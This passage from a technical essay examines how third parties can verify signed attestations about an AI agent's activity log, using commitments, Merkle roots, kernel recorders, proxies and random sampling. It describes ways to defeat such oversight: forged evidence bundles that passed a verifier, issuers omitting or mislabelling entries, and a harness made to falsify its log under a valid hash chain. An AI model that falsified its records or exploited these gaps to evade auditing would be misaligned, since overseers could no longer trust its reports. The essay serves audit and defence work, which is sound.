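VeritasActa overstates this form of erasure by calling it "provable", since nobody can prove that no copy of the secret exists. The operator also has to delete the payloads. If one master secret is used for everything, destroying it to erase one person's data would make everyone else's commitments unopenable. Farley therefore allows derived salts only if destroying one person's secret leaves other people's commitments intact, and recommends fresh random salts as the default.

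Erasing the salt for entry 4 also removes evidence, because the issuer can no longer show what the blocked connection was. This would benefit an issuer that had mislabelled the connection. Mih requires operators to keep the salts and values for as long as anyone may need them opened. An issuer could state that period alongside the attestation so that a customer knows how long it has to raise a dispute.

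**Keys for individual entries.** *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event's payload with its own key. It derives a key for each epoch (a batch of events under one Merkle root) from a master secret, then derives the event keys from the epoch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot derive the others.

This works while the operator chooses what to hand over. If a court orders the operator to surrender an epoch key, the recipient can decrypt every event in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their design does not protect against this kind of compelled disclosure. To erase a payload, the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch key, because anyone who still has it can regenerate the event keys. Random salts for each entry limit the damage better, since no single secret unlocks a whole batch, but a court can still order the operator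 to hand over all the salts.

The encryption also leaves some payloads open to guessing. Each event's public record contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, and the paper mentions no salt. A reader could therefore test guesses against the hash without any key, even after the operator had destroyed the keys. A payload with all eight of the recorder's fields, including return values, will often be hard to guess, but a short or repetitive one may not be. A salted commitment would prevent this kind of testing.

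### How the published designs differ

Farley's, Mih's and Sabey's drafts are individual submissions to the IETF, not standards, and each expires after six months unless the author renews it. None produces the attestation described here, but each contains useful parts.

| Design | Readable in each record | Hidden content | Salt | Scope of one commitment structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farley, commitment mode | Fields the issuer leaves open | Salted hash of each hidden field | At least 16 bytes | Tree over one record's fields |
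| Mih, selective disclosure | Decision, action type, effect status and others | Salted hash of each hidden field | 16 bytes | Lists of hashes in one record |
| Sabey | Transfer identifier and date | Salted hash of each claim and piece of evidence | 32 bytes | Lists of hashes in one receipt |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Tool name, time, recorder | Payload hash, with the payload encrypted elsewhere | None mentioned | Tree over a batch of events |
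| Illustration here | Category and outcome | One salted hash of the payload | 32 bytes | Tree over the whole log |

**Farley's receipts.** Without commitment mode, a receipt shows the tool's name and the decision, so a verifier with every receipt could count the refusals. An "allow" receipt records only that the policy permitted the action, and Farley warns against treating it as evidence that the tool ran. For claim A, this errs on the safe side because it counts a permitted connection as egress even if the connection never took place. The receipt may also include a field containing a plain hash of the tool's input or output, its size and, optionally, its first 256 characters. An issuer that wants to keep payloads private should omit this field.

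Commitment mode adds a Merkle tree over the fields of a single receipt. Each leaf contains one field's name, value and salt. Including the name prevents the issuer from presenting one field's value as another's. A separate hash chain links the receipts, so this tree does not replace a root over the whole log.

An issuer can combine the two trees. In the illustration, opening entry 3 reveals both the file's path and everything the agent wrote to it, because a single hash covers the whole payload. If the issuer instead used the root of a Farley-style field tree as C3, it could open the path and keep the content hidden. The root is also 32 bytes, so the row would still take 34 bytes.

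**Mih's capsules.** Mih comes closest to category disclosure in its rules on what must stay readable. An operator may hide who ran the agent, which developer built it and why a rule stopped an action, but not the decision or whether a human made it. Claim B can therefore be counted from the readable fields. One of Mih's motivating cases is an operator showing that a check blocked an action without revealing who started the action.

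Claim A is less certain. The general action type stays visible, but in the draft's example it is "decide", which reveals nothing about network traffic. The operator may hide a separate field that holds the logical type of the action's effect, so an issuer making claim A would have to promise to keep that field visible. Implementers also need to check that the drafts still match. The selective-disclosure draft, from June 2026, builds on version 01 of the main Capsule draft, which Mih had updated to version 04 by the end of August.

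Mih also recommends adding decoys, random hashes that correspond to no real field, so that a reader cannot tell how many fields the operator has hidden. A verifier treats any unopened hash as a decoy. Decoys are reasonable inside a payload, but using them for entries would ruin a claim about the whole log, because a decoy would look the same as a hidden network connection.

Sabey leaves out decoys for a related reason. Its strongest check applies only once the holder has opened every commitment in a receipt, and with decoys present a verifier could never tell whether that had happened. The drawback is that anyone can see how many pieces of evidence a receipt contains. Category disclosure has the same drawback, because its signed entry count reveals how many entries the log contains.

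Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, keeps the tool's name readable but puts the policy's verdict in the payload. Without the keys, someone with every event record could look for network tools but could not count blocked actions. Moving the verdict into the readable part would fix this and add one byte per event. On synthetic workloads, the recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes for each, so the extra byte would hardly change either figure.

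## Recomputing the result as a third party

To check an attestation, a verifier needs the signed message, one row per entry and the published classification rules. No published procedure fits this scheme, so the one below is part of the illustration. Its steps largely follow the order in *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an Internet-Draft on signed records of agent actions, in which verifiers work through twelve steps and stop at the first failure.

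### The procedure

1. Obtain the issuer's public key from somewhere other than the attestation. If no key is available, the verifier has no answer, and this is no evidence against the issuer.
2. Check the signature on the message. If it fails, someone altered the message, someone else signed it, or the two sides' software produced different bytes from the same content.
3. Compare the run identifier, period, rule version, policy version and predicates with the question asked. If they differ, the attestation may be genuine, but it answers another question.
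4. Count the rows. There must be at least one, the number must equal the signed entry count, and the indices must run from 0 without gaps or repeats. If not, the list is incomplete or padded.
5. Rebuild every leaf from its row, then the root, and compare it with the signed root. If they differ, these are not the rows the issuer committed to.
6. Evaluate each predicate on the disclosed categories and outcomes. If the rules do not define one of the labels, there is no result.
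7. Compare the results with the signed ones. If they differ, the issuer signed a false statement about its own labels.

Only a failure at step 7 shows that the issuer is at fault. If step 5 fails, anyone who handled the file could have changed the rows. By step 7, the signature has tied the issuer to the root, and the root to the rows, so anyone holding the file can demonstrate the contradiction.

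Msebenzi's draft separates "invalid", where the verifier found a key but the record failed against it, from "unverifiable", where the verifier could not finish. It forbids merging the two because the remedies differ. A customer who cannot reach the key can try again later, but one who finds a bad signature needs an explanation from the issuer. A false result at step 7 should have its own verdict. Msebenzi's draft does not need one because its records contain no predicate over the log.

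Step 4 requires at least one row because "no allowed network entry" is true of an empty list. Msebenzi likewise does not treat an empty file as valid.

### The example run and three altered versions

A customer asks about run 0417 and takes the issuer's key from the issuer's website. The signature is valid. The run, period and versions in the message are correct, and there are eight rows, numbered 0 to 7. The customer rebuilds the eight leaves and seven nodes from those rows alone, and the root matches the signed one.

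Claims A and B are both true of these rows, which matches the signed results, so the attestation passes.

**The issuer signs "at most one blocked action: true".** The log is unchanged, so the first five steps pass. Step 6 finds two blocked entries and returns "false", so step 7 fails. If the issuer had signed "false", all seven steps would have passed, so a customer has to read both the signed result and the verifier's verdict.

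Suppose someone relabels entry 4 as an allowed file read after signing. Both claims are still true of the altered rows, which now contain only one blocked action, so a verifier that only evaluated the predicates would accept them. Step 5 catches the change because the rebuilt root no longer matches the signed one. The mismatch does not reveal which row changed. The credential in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* includes every leaf hash, which would identify the changed row but adds 32 bytes per entry.

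Msebenzi's test files include a record made this way, with one element changed and the old signature left in place. A verifier may reject it at any step, but a verifier that accepts it does not conform to the draft.

Suppose someone wants to pass off run 0398, which had no blocked actions, as run 0417. If they put run 0398's root into the message for run 0417, the signature no longer matches and step 2 fails. If they hand over the whole attestation for run 0398, with its own rows and valid signature, only step 3 fails, because the run identifier is wrong. But if the issuer signs run 0398's root under the identifier 0417 and supplies the matching rows, all seven steps pass. A third party can then detect the substitution only with an earlier copy of the real root or an independent record of the run.

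### Accepting the signed answer without recomputing it

A verifier that stops after step 2 would accept "at most one blocked action". The designs that avoid this make recomputation part of the check. *CATP* (2026), which covers authorisation and audit for local agents, requires the verifier to check an export of the log as well as the signature on a receipt. The audit tool in *Janus* (2026) authenticates the log, then rederives every recorded verdict from the inputs stored with it and lists any verdicts those inputs do not support. Without a key, it reports the log as unauthenticated.

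Software can also appear to recompute a result without comparing anything. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes an offline verifier for bundles of agent evidence. An outside engineer submitted a bundle that declared 9,999 verdicts, although the real evidence contained three. The engineer had replaced the contents of the evidence file with the text "null" and updated the file's hash. The verifier had no evidence from which to recompute the total, so it found no mismatch and reported a pass.

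Hill fixed this and then found four more forgeries, each of which has a counterpart here:

| Forgery in Hill's verifier | Why it passed | Rule for an activity log |
|---|---|---|
| Totals written as text, such as "9999" in quotation marks | The verifier compared only numbers | Reject a limit or count of the wrong type |
| One check deleted from the bundle | The bundle listed the checks to run | The verifier, not the issuer, decides what to evaluate |
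| "Critical" in place of "critical" on failed cases | Unknown labels had a weight of zero | Stop at an undefined label, or "Blocked" may drop out of the count |
| Identifying fields deleted | The verifier skipped a comparison if the field was missing | Treat a missing run identifier as a failure |

To measure how well the tests covered such cases, Hill disabled the verifier's 112 refusals one at a time. For 75 of them, no test failed. Fixing the four forgeries barely helped, as the tests then covered 39 of 119 refusals. Writing tests for the refusals raised coverage to 112 of the 119. Hill studied only one verifier, which was Hill's own, but the method is easy to copy. The altered versions of run 0417 already provide bad inputs for steps 2, 3, 5 and 7, but the other steps need their own.

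The same fault can last for weeks in a running system. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) report that a verifier in their enterprise product checked nothing for fifty days while its status was "ready". The status depended on the absence of errors, and a disconnected verifier produces none. The fault would be visible if each verdict included the number of rows examined.

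### Trusting a key that came with the attestation

If the verifier takes the public key from the attestation, a forger can relabel entry 4, rebuild the tree, sign the new root with a fresh key and enclose the matching public key. Steps 2 to 7 will then pass. Farley forbids verifiers from relying on an enclosed key without independently confirming it, and calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. The draft lacked this rule until a public stress test of version 01 revealed the omission.

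Including a key with the evidence does no harm if the software makes clear what a pass then means. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source agent recorder whose evidence bundles include the signing key. Unless the user supplies the expected key, a pass shows only that the bundle is consistent with itself, and the output warns that nothing ties the signature to a particular signer.

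A web address for the key inside the attestation has the same weakness, since a forger can insert their own address and sign the result. Msebenzi allows such an address but requires the verifier to report which key it used and where it found that key. The draft also restricts what the verifier may fetch, because an address in an unchecked file could direct the verifier to a machine on its own internal network.

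Farley accepts either a key list on the issuer's domain, if the verifier can authenticate the domain, or a key the verifier stored beforehand. Disputes may arise long after the run, when the issuer has replaced its key. For disputes between organisations, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, have the reviewer collect key fingerprints through a trusted channel and keep dated records of replaced and revoked keys. Their prototype does not automate these steps. An issuer can help by leaving old public keys online, as Msebenzi recommends.

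### Different bytes and different meanings

Hashes and signatures are computed over bytes, but predicates depend on what those bytes mean. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) sorts the resulting faults into two kinds, those where several byte strings have the same meaning and those where one byte string has several meanings. The leaves in the illustration avoid both because they have fixed widths, but the signed message could have either fault if it is in JSON.

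An honest attestation can fail verification if the same content can be encoded as different bytes. *OpenAgenet* (2026), which specifies infrastructure for networks of agents, warns that programming languages handle 1 and 1.0, empty fields and escaped characters differently. If the issuer signs an entry count of 8 and the verifier's software rewrites it as 8.0 before checking, step 2 can fail even though nobody tampered with anything. Farley's format adds another risk because two receipt layouts are in use, each with its own rule for which bytes the signature covers. Hill's hashes stopped matching when a default installation of Git for Windows changed the files' line endings as it copied them. The simplest protection is to check the signature against the exact bytes received, before any software parses them.

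That does not help when one byte string has two meanings. A JSON object can contain the field "limit" twice, first as 1 and then as 2. A parser that keeps the first value evaluates "at most one blocked action", while one that keeps the last evaluates "at most two", and the signature is valid for both. Msebenzi therefore has verifiers reject duplicate fields and any number that changes when software reads it and writes it back. The draft's reference implementation does not yet catch every such number.

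Category codes can also be ambiguous, because the root fixes the codes but not their definitions. If the verifier uses an old table in which the code for "network connection" meant something else, the first five steps can pass while step 6 gives the wrong answer. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, a companion to the *Five Primitives* paper, describes a Python client whose table for classifying data fields came to differ from the server's. Neither program detected the mismatch, because each behaved correctly according to its own table. The server and main client now take their tables from one shared declaration. A signed hash of the classification rules protects a verifier from the same problem.

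### Exports that cover only part of the period

An export can be missing records even if every record in it verifies. Oswal and Cadeddu's product lets customers export evidence and check it with an independent tool, so each export has to state which period it covers and whether it includes all the records from that period. In their first version, the completeness field fell back on a reassuring default when the software could not determine the answer. They changed it to return "false" in that case. Full exports will sometimes be marked "false" as a result, but customers can clear that up by asking, which they would not do if an incomplete export were marked as full.

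By design, each CATP export contains the day's log only up to the action in question, so a receipt for an action at noon cannot support a claim about the afternoon. Farley tells verifiers without a signed count to report only that the records are intact.

Step 4 detects missing entries in the list for a single run, but a claim about the whole of March needs a further check for missing runs. If the agent ran 412 times and the issuer supplies attestations for only 400 of those runs, all 400 can pass. The issuer should therefore sign a list of the month's runs, or number the runs consecutively, as Zhang numbers log entries, so that the verifier can look for gaps. Neither measure reveals a run that the issuer never listed or numbered.

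### The cost of checking 10,000 entries

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, performing one "compression" for each, and adds at least 9 bytes of padding. A leaf's 43 bytes fit into one block with the padding, and a node's 65 bytes need two. With 10,000 entries, the cost is:

10,000 × 1 + 9,999 × 2 = 29,998 compressions

Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured 1,361 milliseconds to compute a root over one million stored leaf hashes and found that the time grows in proportion to the number of leaves, which suggests about 14 milliseconds for 10,000 leaves. Hashing the leaves too might bring the total to 20 to 30 milliseconds. Checking the one signature and reading through the labels once add little, so downloading the 340 KB of rows will often take longer than verifying them.

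A full check of a million entries takes the same recorder around two seconds with its database included. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier target of 200 milliseconds, which no release had met, and recommends treating a full check as a scheduled audit. Two seconds hardly matters to a customer who checks an attestation once.

### The conclusion a pass permits

According to *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a valid receipt shows only that a particular key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Recomputing the result also shows that the predicate is true, but only of the labels, because the verifier has not seen any payloads or watched the agent. For run 0417, a pass shows that the issuer committed to eight labelled entries and that claims A and B are true of those labels.

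## Checking that the log is complete and its labels are true

All seven steps can pass even if the agent uploaded a file during run 0417. The issuer could have left the upload out of the log or recorded it as a file read. The root would reveal neither, because the issuer computes it after writing the entries and choosing their labels.

### Why the issuer's own records cannot show that nothing happened

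The verifier would receive the same eight rows, root and signature in two possible versions of run 0417. In the first, the agent did exactly what the eight entries describe. In the second, it also connected to an outside server between entries 5 and 6, and the environment allowed the connection. The issuer dropped that record before building the tree and numbered the remaining entries 0 to 7. Claim A is true of the first version and false of the second, so the verifier cannot tell from these materials whether the claim is true.

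Zhao turns this into a proof. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit an action but never records one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot change those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all its records. A decision rule is sound if it supports only true claims and contradicts only false ones. Three results matter here:

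- **Lemma 1.** If a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, and the claim holds in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both. It has to give both worlds the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong in one while "contradicted" would be wrong in the other.
- **Corollary 1.** Suppose any world could gain a violating action without any change to the independent records the rule reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, add a violating action that the audited party omits. The records stay the same and the claim becomes false, so Lemma 1 applies.
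- **Corollary 3.** Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the submitted entries cannot justify "supported" either, because an omitted action changes none of them.

Corollary 3 applies directly to category disclosure. Even if the issuer published the root on a public log as soon as the run ended, this would reveal nothing about an action that was never added to the tree.

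The proof assumes only that the issuer could omit an action, not that it is dishonest. A customer may still believe claim A because it trusts the issuer, but the Merkle tree provides no further evidence for the claim.

Wang (2026) gives a more general test in *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on ODRL, a language for expressing permissions and prohibitions. A fact is determinable if it is the same in any two histories that look the same to the observer. Let Ω map a history to what the observer sees, and let D map it to the value of the fact in question. D is determinable exactly when D = g ∘ Ω for some function g, so that the answer can be computed from the observation alone. Two histories with the same observation but different answers prove that no such g exists, and the two versions of run 0417 are such a pair.

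Zhao's corollaries give only necessary conditions for support, while Wang's test also identifies when evidence is sufficient. A program can group a finite list of possible histories by observation and output either a decision table or a counterexample pair. The hard part is deciding which histories to list. If the list omits every history in which a connection bypasses the proxy, claim A becomes determinable, but the answer is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing can bypass the proxy.

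### Testing a log that is false from the start

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain can reveal that a log was false when it was written. A harness, the program that calls tools on a model's behalf, usually writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes over the false log.

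The sandbox kept its own ledger, outside the harness, of every message between harness and model, every process started and every file changed. The researchers exposed all 28 falsehoods by comparing this ledger with the log. Items in the ledger but not in the log were omissions, and items in the log but not in the ledger were fabrications.

In that test the researchers knew beforehand what was false. For a later test, they fixed the comparison rules in advance, ran 84 sessions with another vendor's model, and altered one item in each of 66 copied logs. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

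It did find real omissions in 15 of those originals, all from SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the refusal. Messages were missing for this or a similar reason from 19 of its 28 runs. Nobody intended to deceive, but a count of blocked actions based on such a log could be too low.

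Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues asked language models and people whether logs had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while a majority vote of human readers flagged 37% and 10%. The same model did little better than guessing when a reply was missing, calling 7 of 14 such logs unfaithful but also 5 of 13 honest ones. These readers had the full contents, and a verifier who sees only categories and outcomes has far less evidence.

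An issuer will usually have to arrange the second record itself. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's software.

### Removing the newest entries

An issuer can also delete entries after writing them. In a test of *CATP*, someone other than the operator kept a checkpoint of the first 400 entries of a 600-entry hash chain. Cutting the chain to 350 entries was detectable because the checkpoint proved that at least 400 had existed. Cutting it to 550 was not detectable, since the first 400 were still in place. Without the checkpoint, neither cut could have been detected from the chain.

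For a twelve-minute run, the customer's copy of the signed root and count is a sufficient checkpoint. For a month-long run, the issuer could send the customer the current root and entry count every hour, which would limit unnoticed deletion to entries from the last hour. If a delivery fails, that period grows until the next one succeeds. *CATP* prepares checkpoints but leaves publishing them to the operator.

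The verifier also needs to know where its expected number of entries came from. In the Internet-Draft *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, Doğru (2026) warns that readers may think the records prove their own completeness when the expected number came from elsewhere. In the example, the issuer supplies the count of 8, so the count does not show that the agent took only six actions between opening and closing the session.

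### Recording an action before it takes effect

One remedy is to make logging a condition of acting. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe K-Veritas, a tool that signs records of experiments and agent sessions. They call a log complete "by construction" if no designated action can take effect before its entry is in the log. K-Veritas handles a session in three steps:

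1. A server signs an opening record that lists which kinds of action need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes and the creation of sub-agents.
2. A hook at the point where the agent calls its tools adds an entry to a hash chain before each such action goes ahead.
3. At the end, the server signs the last hash in the chain.

The server receives only hashes, and the operator never holds the signing key. Telling the agent to log its own actions would not ensure a complete log, because a bug could let it act without adding an entry.

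*CATP* uses the same ordering. It writes each decision to disk before permitting the action, and blocks the action if the write fails. This added a median of about 85 milliseconds per tool call. Writing first also provided the only log entry for one permitted file edit, because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never sent the event that should follow a completed action.

The guarantee applies only to the designated kinds of action, so a list of tool calls would not cover the connections that entry 2's program makes.

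The hook also runs on the operator's machine. Keita and Homan acknowledge that software alone cannot stop someone who controls the operating system, and that their tool does not cover runs outside it. Their claim that the design "admits no unlogged designated action" is therefore sound for an agent that cannot bypass the hook. Corollary 1 still applies to an operator who can bypass it, unless something such as trusted hardware removes that ability.

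### Recording in the kernel

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel can therefore capture the actions of both the agent and its child processes. Several designs use eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses it to capture system calls and the text of encrypted network traffic.

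*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks data that passes between processes through files. When a monitored process writes a file, the recorder marks the file and then any process that reads it. In a controlled test, this method reconstructed a chain of events that was missing from the application's own trace. It could also help with synchronised folders, because a program that copies the agent's file to the cloud must first read it. The measured slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%.

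Agent-Warden alone could not support either claim. It records processes and ordinary files but not the network connections needed for claim A. It also ignores failed operations, so it could not count the blocked actions for claim B.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, come closer to what claim A needs. Their system, AEGIS, monitors agents on shared research computers and records six system calls, including those for opening a file, starting a program, connecting to another machine and sending data. It records a call when a program makes it, so failed attempts appear too. By default, each machine sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier every second. In a test that only opened connections, the recorder added about 4% to the running time.

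Linux programs can also send a packet with sendmsg, a system call that is not among the six and does not require a connection first. A DNS lookup can travel in such a packet, so a recorder for claim A would have to cover sendmsg as well.

A kernel recorder also misses actions that never reach the kernel. If the agent's own permission check refuses to start the program at entry 6, the kernel receives no request. The recorder can also lose events during heavy activity. Cui and colleagues describe event loss as a problem that newer audit systems try to reduce. A recorder should therefore report how many events it dropped.

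The kernel record is independent only if the audited party does not control the machine. In the setting Li and colleagues describe, the research centre runs the recorder and its users run the agents, so the users cannot alter the record. An operator that administers its own server controls both the agent and the kernel, so the kernel record also comes from the audited party.

### Gateways and receipts from the receiving service

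Claim A already requires all outbound traffic to pass through a proxy. If someone other than the issuer runs the proxy, its log is an independent record. Zhao notes that such a gateway must also be impossible to bypass. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 later runs to an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of them. The log from such a proxy is the best evidence available for claim A without special hardware, because even a connection missing from the agent's log has to go through the proxy.

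A gateway's records may not identify the sender. In Zhao's worked example, the mail gateway recorded four emails from the account the agent used, while the agent's log listed three. A person could have used the same account, so the fourth email did not prove that the agent's log was incomplete. Giving the agent an account that no one else can use would remove that doubt.

A gateway is much less useful for claim B. It records entry 4 only if the connection attempt reached the gateway, and it never records the blocked program at entry 6. To verify the count, the issuer would need an independent record from each place where an action can be blocked.

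The service that receives a request can also provide the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds the receipts by the token's hash. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to the log.

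Neither the agent nor its operator can forge these receipts, so they are good evidence that something happened. A missing receipt is poor evidence of inactivity, because an agent that sends data to a thief's server will get no receipt; the thief has no reason to issue one. Figuera also warns that a service could collude with the operator, and that the public log might return ten receipts when twenty exist. All ten would verify, so checking them would not reveal the omission. As of May 2026, no service had adopted Sello.

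Model providers may already store copies of an agent's model calls that could help check the log, without any new protocol. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and all of them matched the sandbox's ledger byte for byte. Claim A does not cover the content of the prompts, but an auditor could check the copies for leaked data if the provider keeps them and the issuer agrees to share them.

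The best choice of record depends on which action the log might be missing:

| Action | Hook before tool calls | Kernel recorder | Gateway | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool connects to an unknown server | Yes | If it covers connections | Yes | Only if the server issues receipts |
| The program from entry 2 opens a connection | No | If it covers connections | Yes | Only if the server issues receipts |
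| The agent's permission check blocks a program | If it records refusals | No | No | No |
| Another program copies the agent's file to the cloud | Only the original write | If it follows files between programs | If that program's traffic passes it | Only if the cloud service issues receipts |
| A prompt to the model contains a secret | Only if it covers model calls | If it captures text before encryption | If it can decrypt the traffic | If the provider keeps copies |

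### Comparing the log with an independent record

A second record is useful only if someone compares it with the log. Doğru's draft sets out a procedure for this, called Coverage Reconciliation. It covers a gateway that controls access to a database and issues a signed receipt for each access. The database counts its own activity separately. The reconciler takes a snapshot of those counters at the start and end of a period, compares the increase with the receipts, and gives each item one of five outcomes. Applied to run 0417 and an independent proxy log, they could look like this:

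| Outcome in the draft | Possible example from run 0417 |
|---|---|
| Matched | Entry 4 and a refused connection in the proxy log |
| Observed without receipt | A connection at 09:07 that appears only in the proxy log |
| Receipted without observation | A network entry for a connection that the agent's own check blocked before it reached the proxy |
| Excluded | The machine's routine clock update, removed under a rule declared beforehand |
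| Indeterminate | A connection at the very end of the session, when the two clocks may disagree |

The draft treats an unmatched item as missing evidence, not as proof of wrongdoing, because clock differences can leave legitimate activity unmatched. In one test, a receipt was timestamped three seconds before the period began, so a strict comparison would have made the matching database activity look like someone bypassing the gateway. The draft now treats such a case as indeterminate. If a counter goes down during the period, the whole comparison fails, so an attacker who resets it gets an error instead of a clean report.

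The draft's matching rule is too loose for claim A. It matches by object (such as a database table), so one receipt for a table can account for any number of further queries to it. If an issuer applied this rule to connections, the blocked attempt at entry 4 could match a later, successful connection to the same server. The comparison for claim A must therefore pair individual connections and check that their outcomes agree.

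The operator also decides what to exclude. Doğru requires every result to list the number of excluded items and the rule that removed each one, but acknowledges that the software treats a housekeeping rule and a rule that hides an auditor's target as equally valid. If the same company runs the gateway and the database, it can also suppress activity in both records.

When only entry categories are disclosed, a member of the public cannot match individual connections in the agent's log to those in the proxy's record, because the addresses are in the undisclosed payloads. They could compare totals if the proxy's operator published how many connections it had allowed and blocked. An auditor would have to see both records and sign the result for a full comparison.

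### When a label is false

If the issuer records an allowed upload as a "file read", the tree makes that label as hard to change as the correct one would be. Doğru's draft warns of the same problem with its other structure, Transformation Evidence. This is a signed statement of how many values of each sensitive kind, such as email addresses, a gateway masked or removed before releasing data. The draft describes it as the signer's assertion, not proof, that the masking took place. A verifier has only the signer's word until they compare the statement with the released data, just as they have only the issuer's word for a category label until the issuer opens the entry.

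Labels can also be wrong by accident. In *CATP*'s tests, Codex reported the tool name "Bash" for both shell commands and file edits. Classification rules based on tool names would label every such edit as a process start. They would also give that label to a shell command that uploads a file. This second error matters more because it would make claim A look true.

Publishing the classification rules lets others check the labels, provided the rules calculate each label from the payload. The rules must also specify which category applies when an action fits two, such as a shell command that uploads a file. Any action the rules do not cover should be labelled "unclassified", and a verifier should not accept claim A while the log has such an entry, because otherwise a gap in the rules would benefit the issuer.

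To check a label, the verifier asks the issuer to open the entry and applies the published rules to the payload. If the rules give a different category, the label is false, and anyone else who receives the opening can confirm this.

The payload itself may be inaccurate. *CATP* reports that its Codex adapter joins a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them. As a result, a command with the single argument "a b" and a command with the separate arguments "a" and "b" had the same commitment, although they produced different output. Opening that commitment could not show which command the agent had run.

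A dishonest issuer can exploit this dependence on its own records by writing false payloads. When the agent uploads a file, the issuer can write a payload that describes a file read and label it "file read". The opening then passes because the label matches the payload. Zhao's model rules this out by assuming that the audited party never invents an action, but aider invented content in 14 of the runs by Dai and colleagues. Openings therefore show whether the issuer followed its classification rules, but checking the payloads requires an independent record, such as a proxy log that contains the upload.

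### How many entries to open

Opening every entry would defeat the purpose of hiding the payloads, so a verifier can open a random sample. Suppose a log has n entries, m of which have false labels, and the verifier opens k different entries. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance of missing every false label follows in three steps:

1. There are C(n, k) possible samples, all equally likely.
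2. A sample misses every false label if all k entries come from the n − m correct ones. There are C(n − m, k) such samples.
3. The chance of a miss is therefore C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

If m is small compared with both n and n − k, this is close to (1 − k/n)^m. Each false label escapes with a chance of about 1 − k/n, and all m have to escape. For a log of 10,000 entries:

| False labels (m) | Chance of missing all, 300 openings | Chance of missing all, 3,000 openings |
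|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.05 | practically zero |

Sampling is good at finding widespread errors. If the issuer's rules mislabelled 100 entries, a verifier who opened 300 entries would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a single hidden upload makes claim A false, and the same verifier would miss it 97% of the time. The verifier would have to open 9,500 entries to have a 95% chance of finding it. Claim B has the same problem in the example run, because one more blocked action would exceed the limit.

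A verifier can do better by concentrating on the categories most likely to contain mistakes. If 400 of the 10,000 entries are labeled as process starts, opening all 400 would find every shell command among them that the rules should have classified as a network connection. A dishonest issuer could anticipate this and hide an upload among the file reads, so the verifier should also sample the other categories at random.

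The verifier must choose the sample after receiving the signed root, or the issuer could put false labels only on entries that won't be opened. Deriving the sample from the root would let anyone repeat the choice, but it would also let the issuer change one salt before signing, recompute the root and see which entries the new sample contains. With ten false labels and 3,000 openings, the issuer would find a sample that misses them all after about 35 attempts on average, and each attempt takes only about sixteen hashes. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the sample with a random number drawn after the issuer has signed.

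The verifier should count a refusal to open an entry as a failed check, because an issuer with something to hide would refuse to open the entries that matter. Honest issuers will want to limit who sees the openings, since a sample of 3,000 entries exposes almost a third of the log's payloads. An auditor bound by confidentiality is therefore a more realistic recipient than the public.

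## What the categories reveal and how to reveal less

Even if the issuer never opens an entry, the rows show more than whether claims A and B are true. Anyone who has the attestation for run 0417 can also see:

- the length of the log: eight entries in twelve minutes
- the order of the actions
- their mix: two file reads, one file write, two process starts and one network connection
- where the blocks fell: on a connection right after a file write, and on a program right after a file read

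The blocks are probably the most useful part to an attacker, because a few dozen attestations from one operator would show which kinds of action its policy stops. A run number of 0417 also suggests that the operator has done at least 417 runs. An operator that wants to hide its total volume could number each customer's runs separately, keeping the numbers consecutive so that a verifier can still notice missing runs.

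### How a sequence can identify a task

Suppose an online shop's agent handles refund requests, and its log has an extra category for human approvals. A routine refund produces a file read, a network connection and a file write. In one day's log this pattern occurs 140 times, and another 12 times with an approval just before the write. A competitor who knows that a person must approve refunds above €500 can work out that the shop handled 152 refunds that day, 12 of them large.

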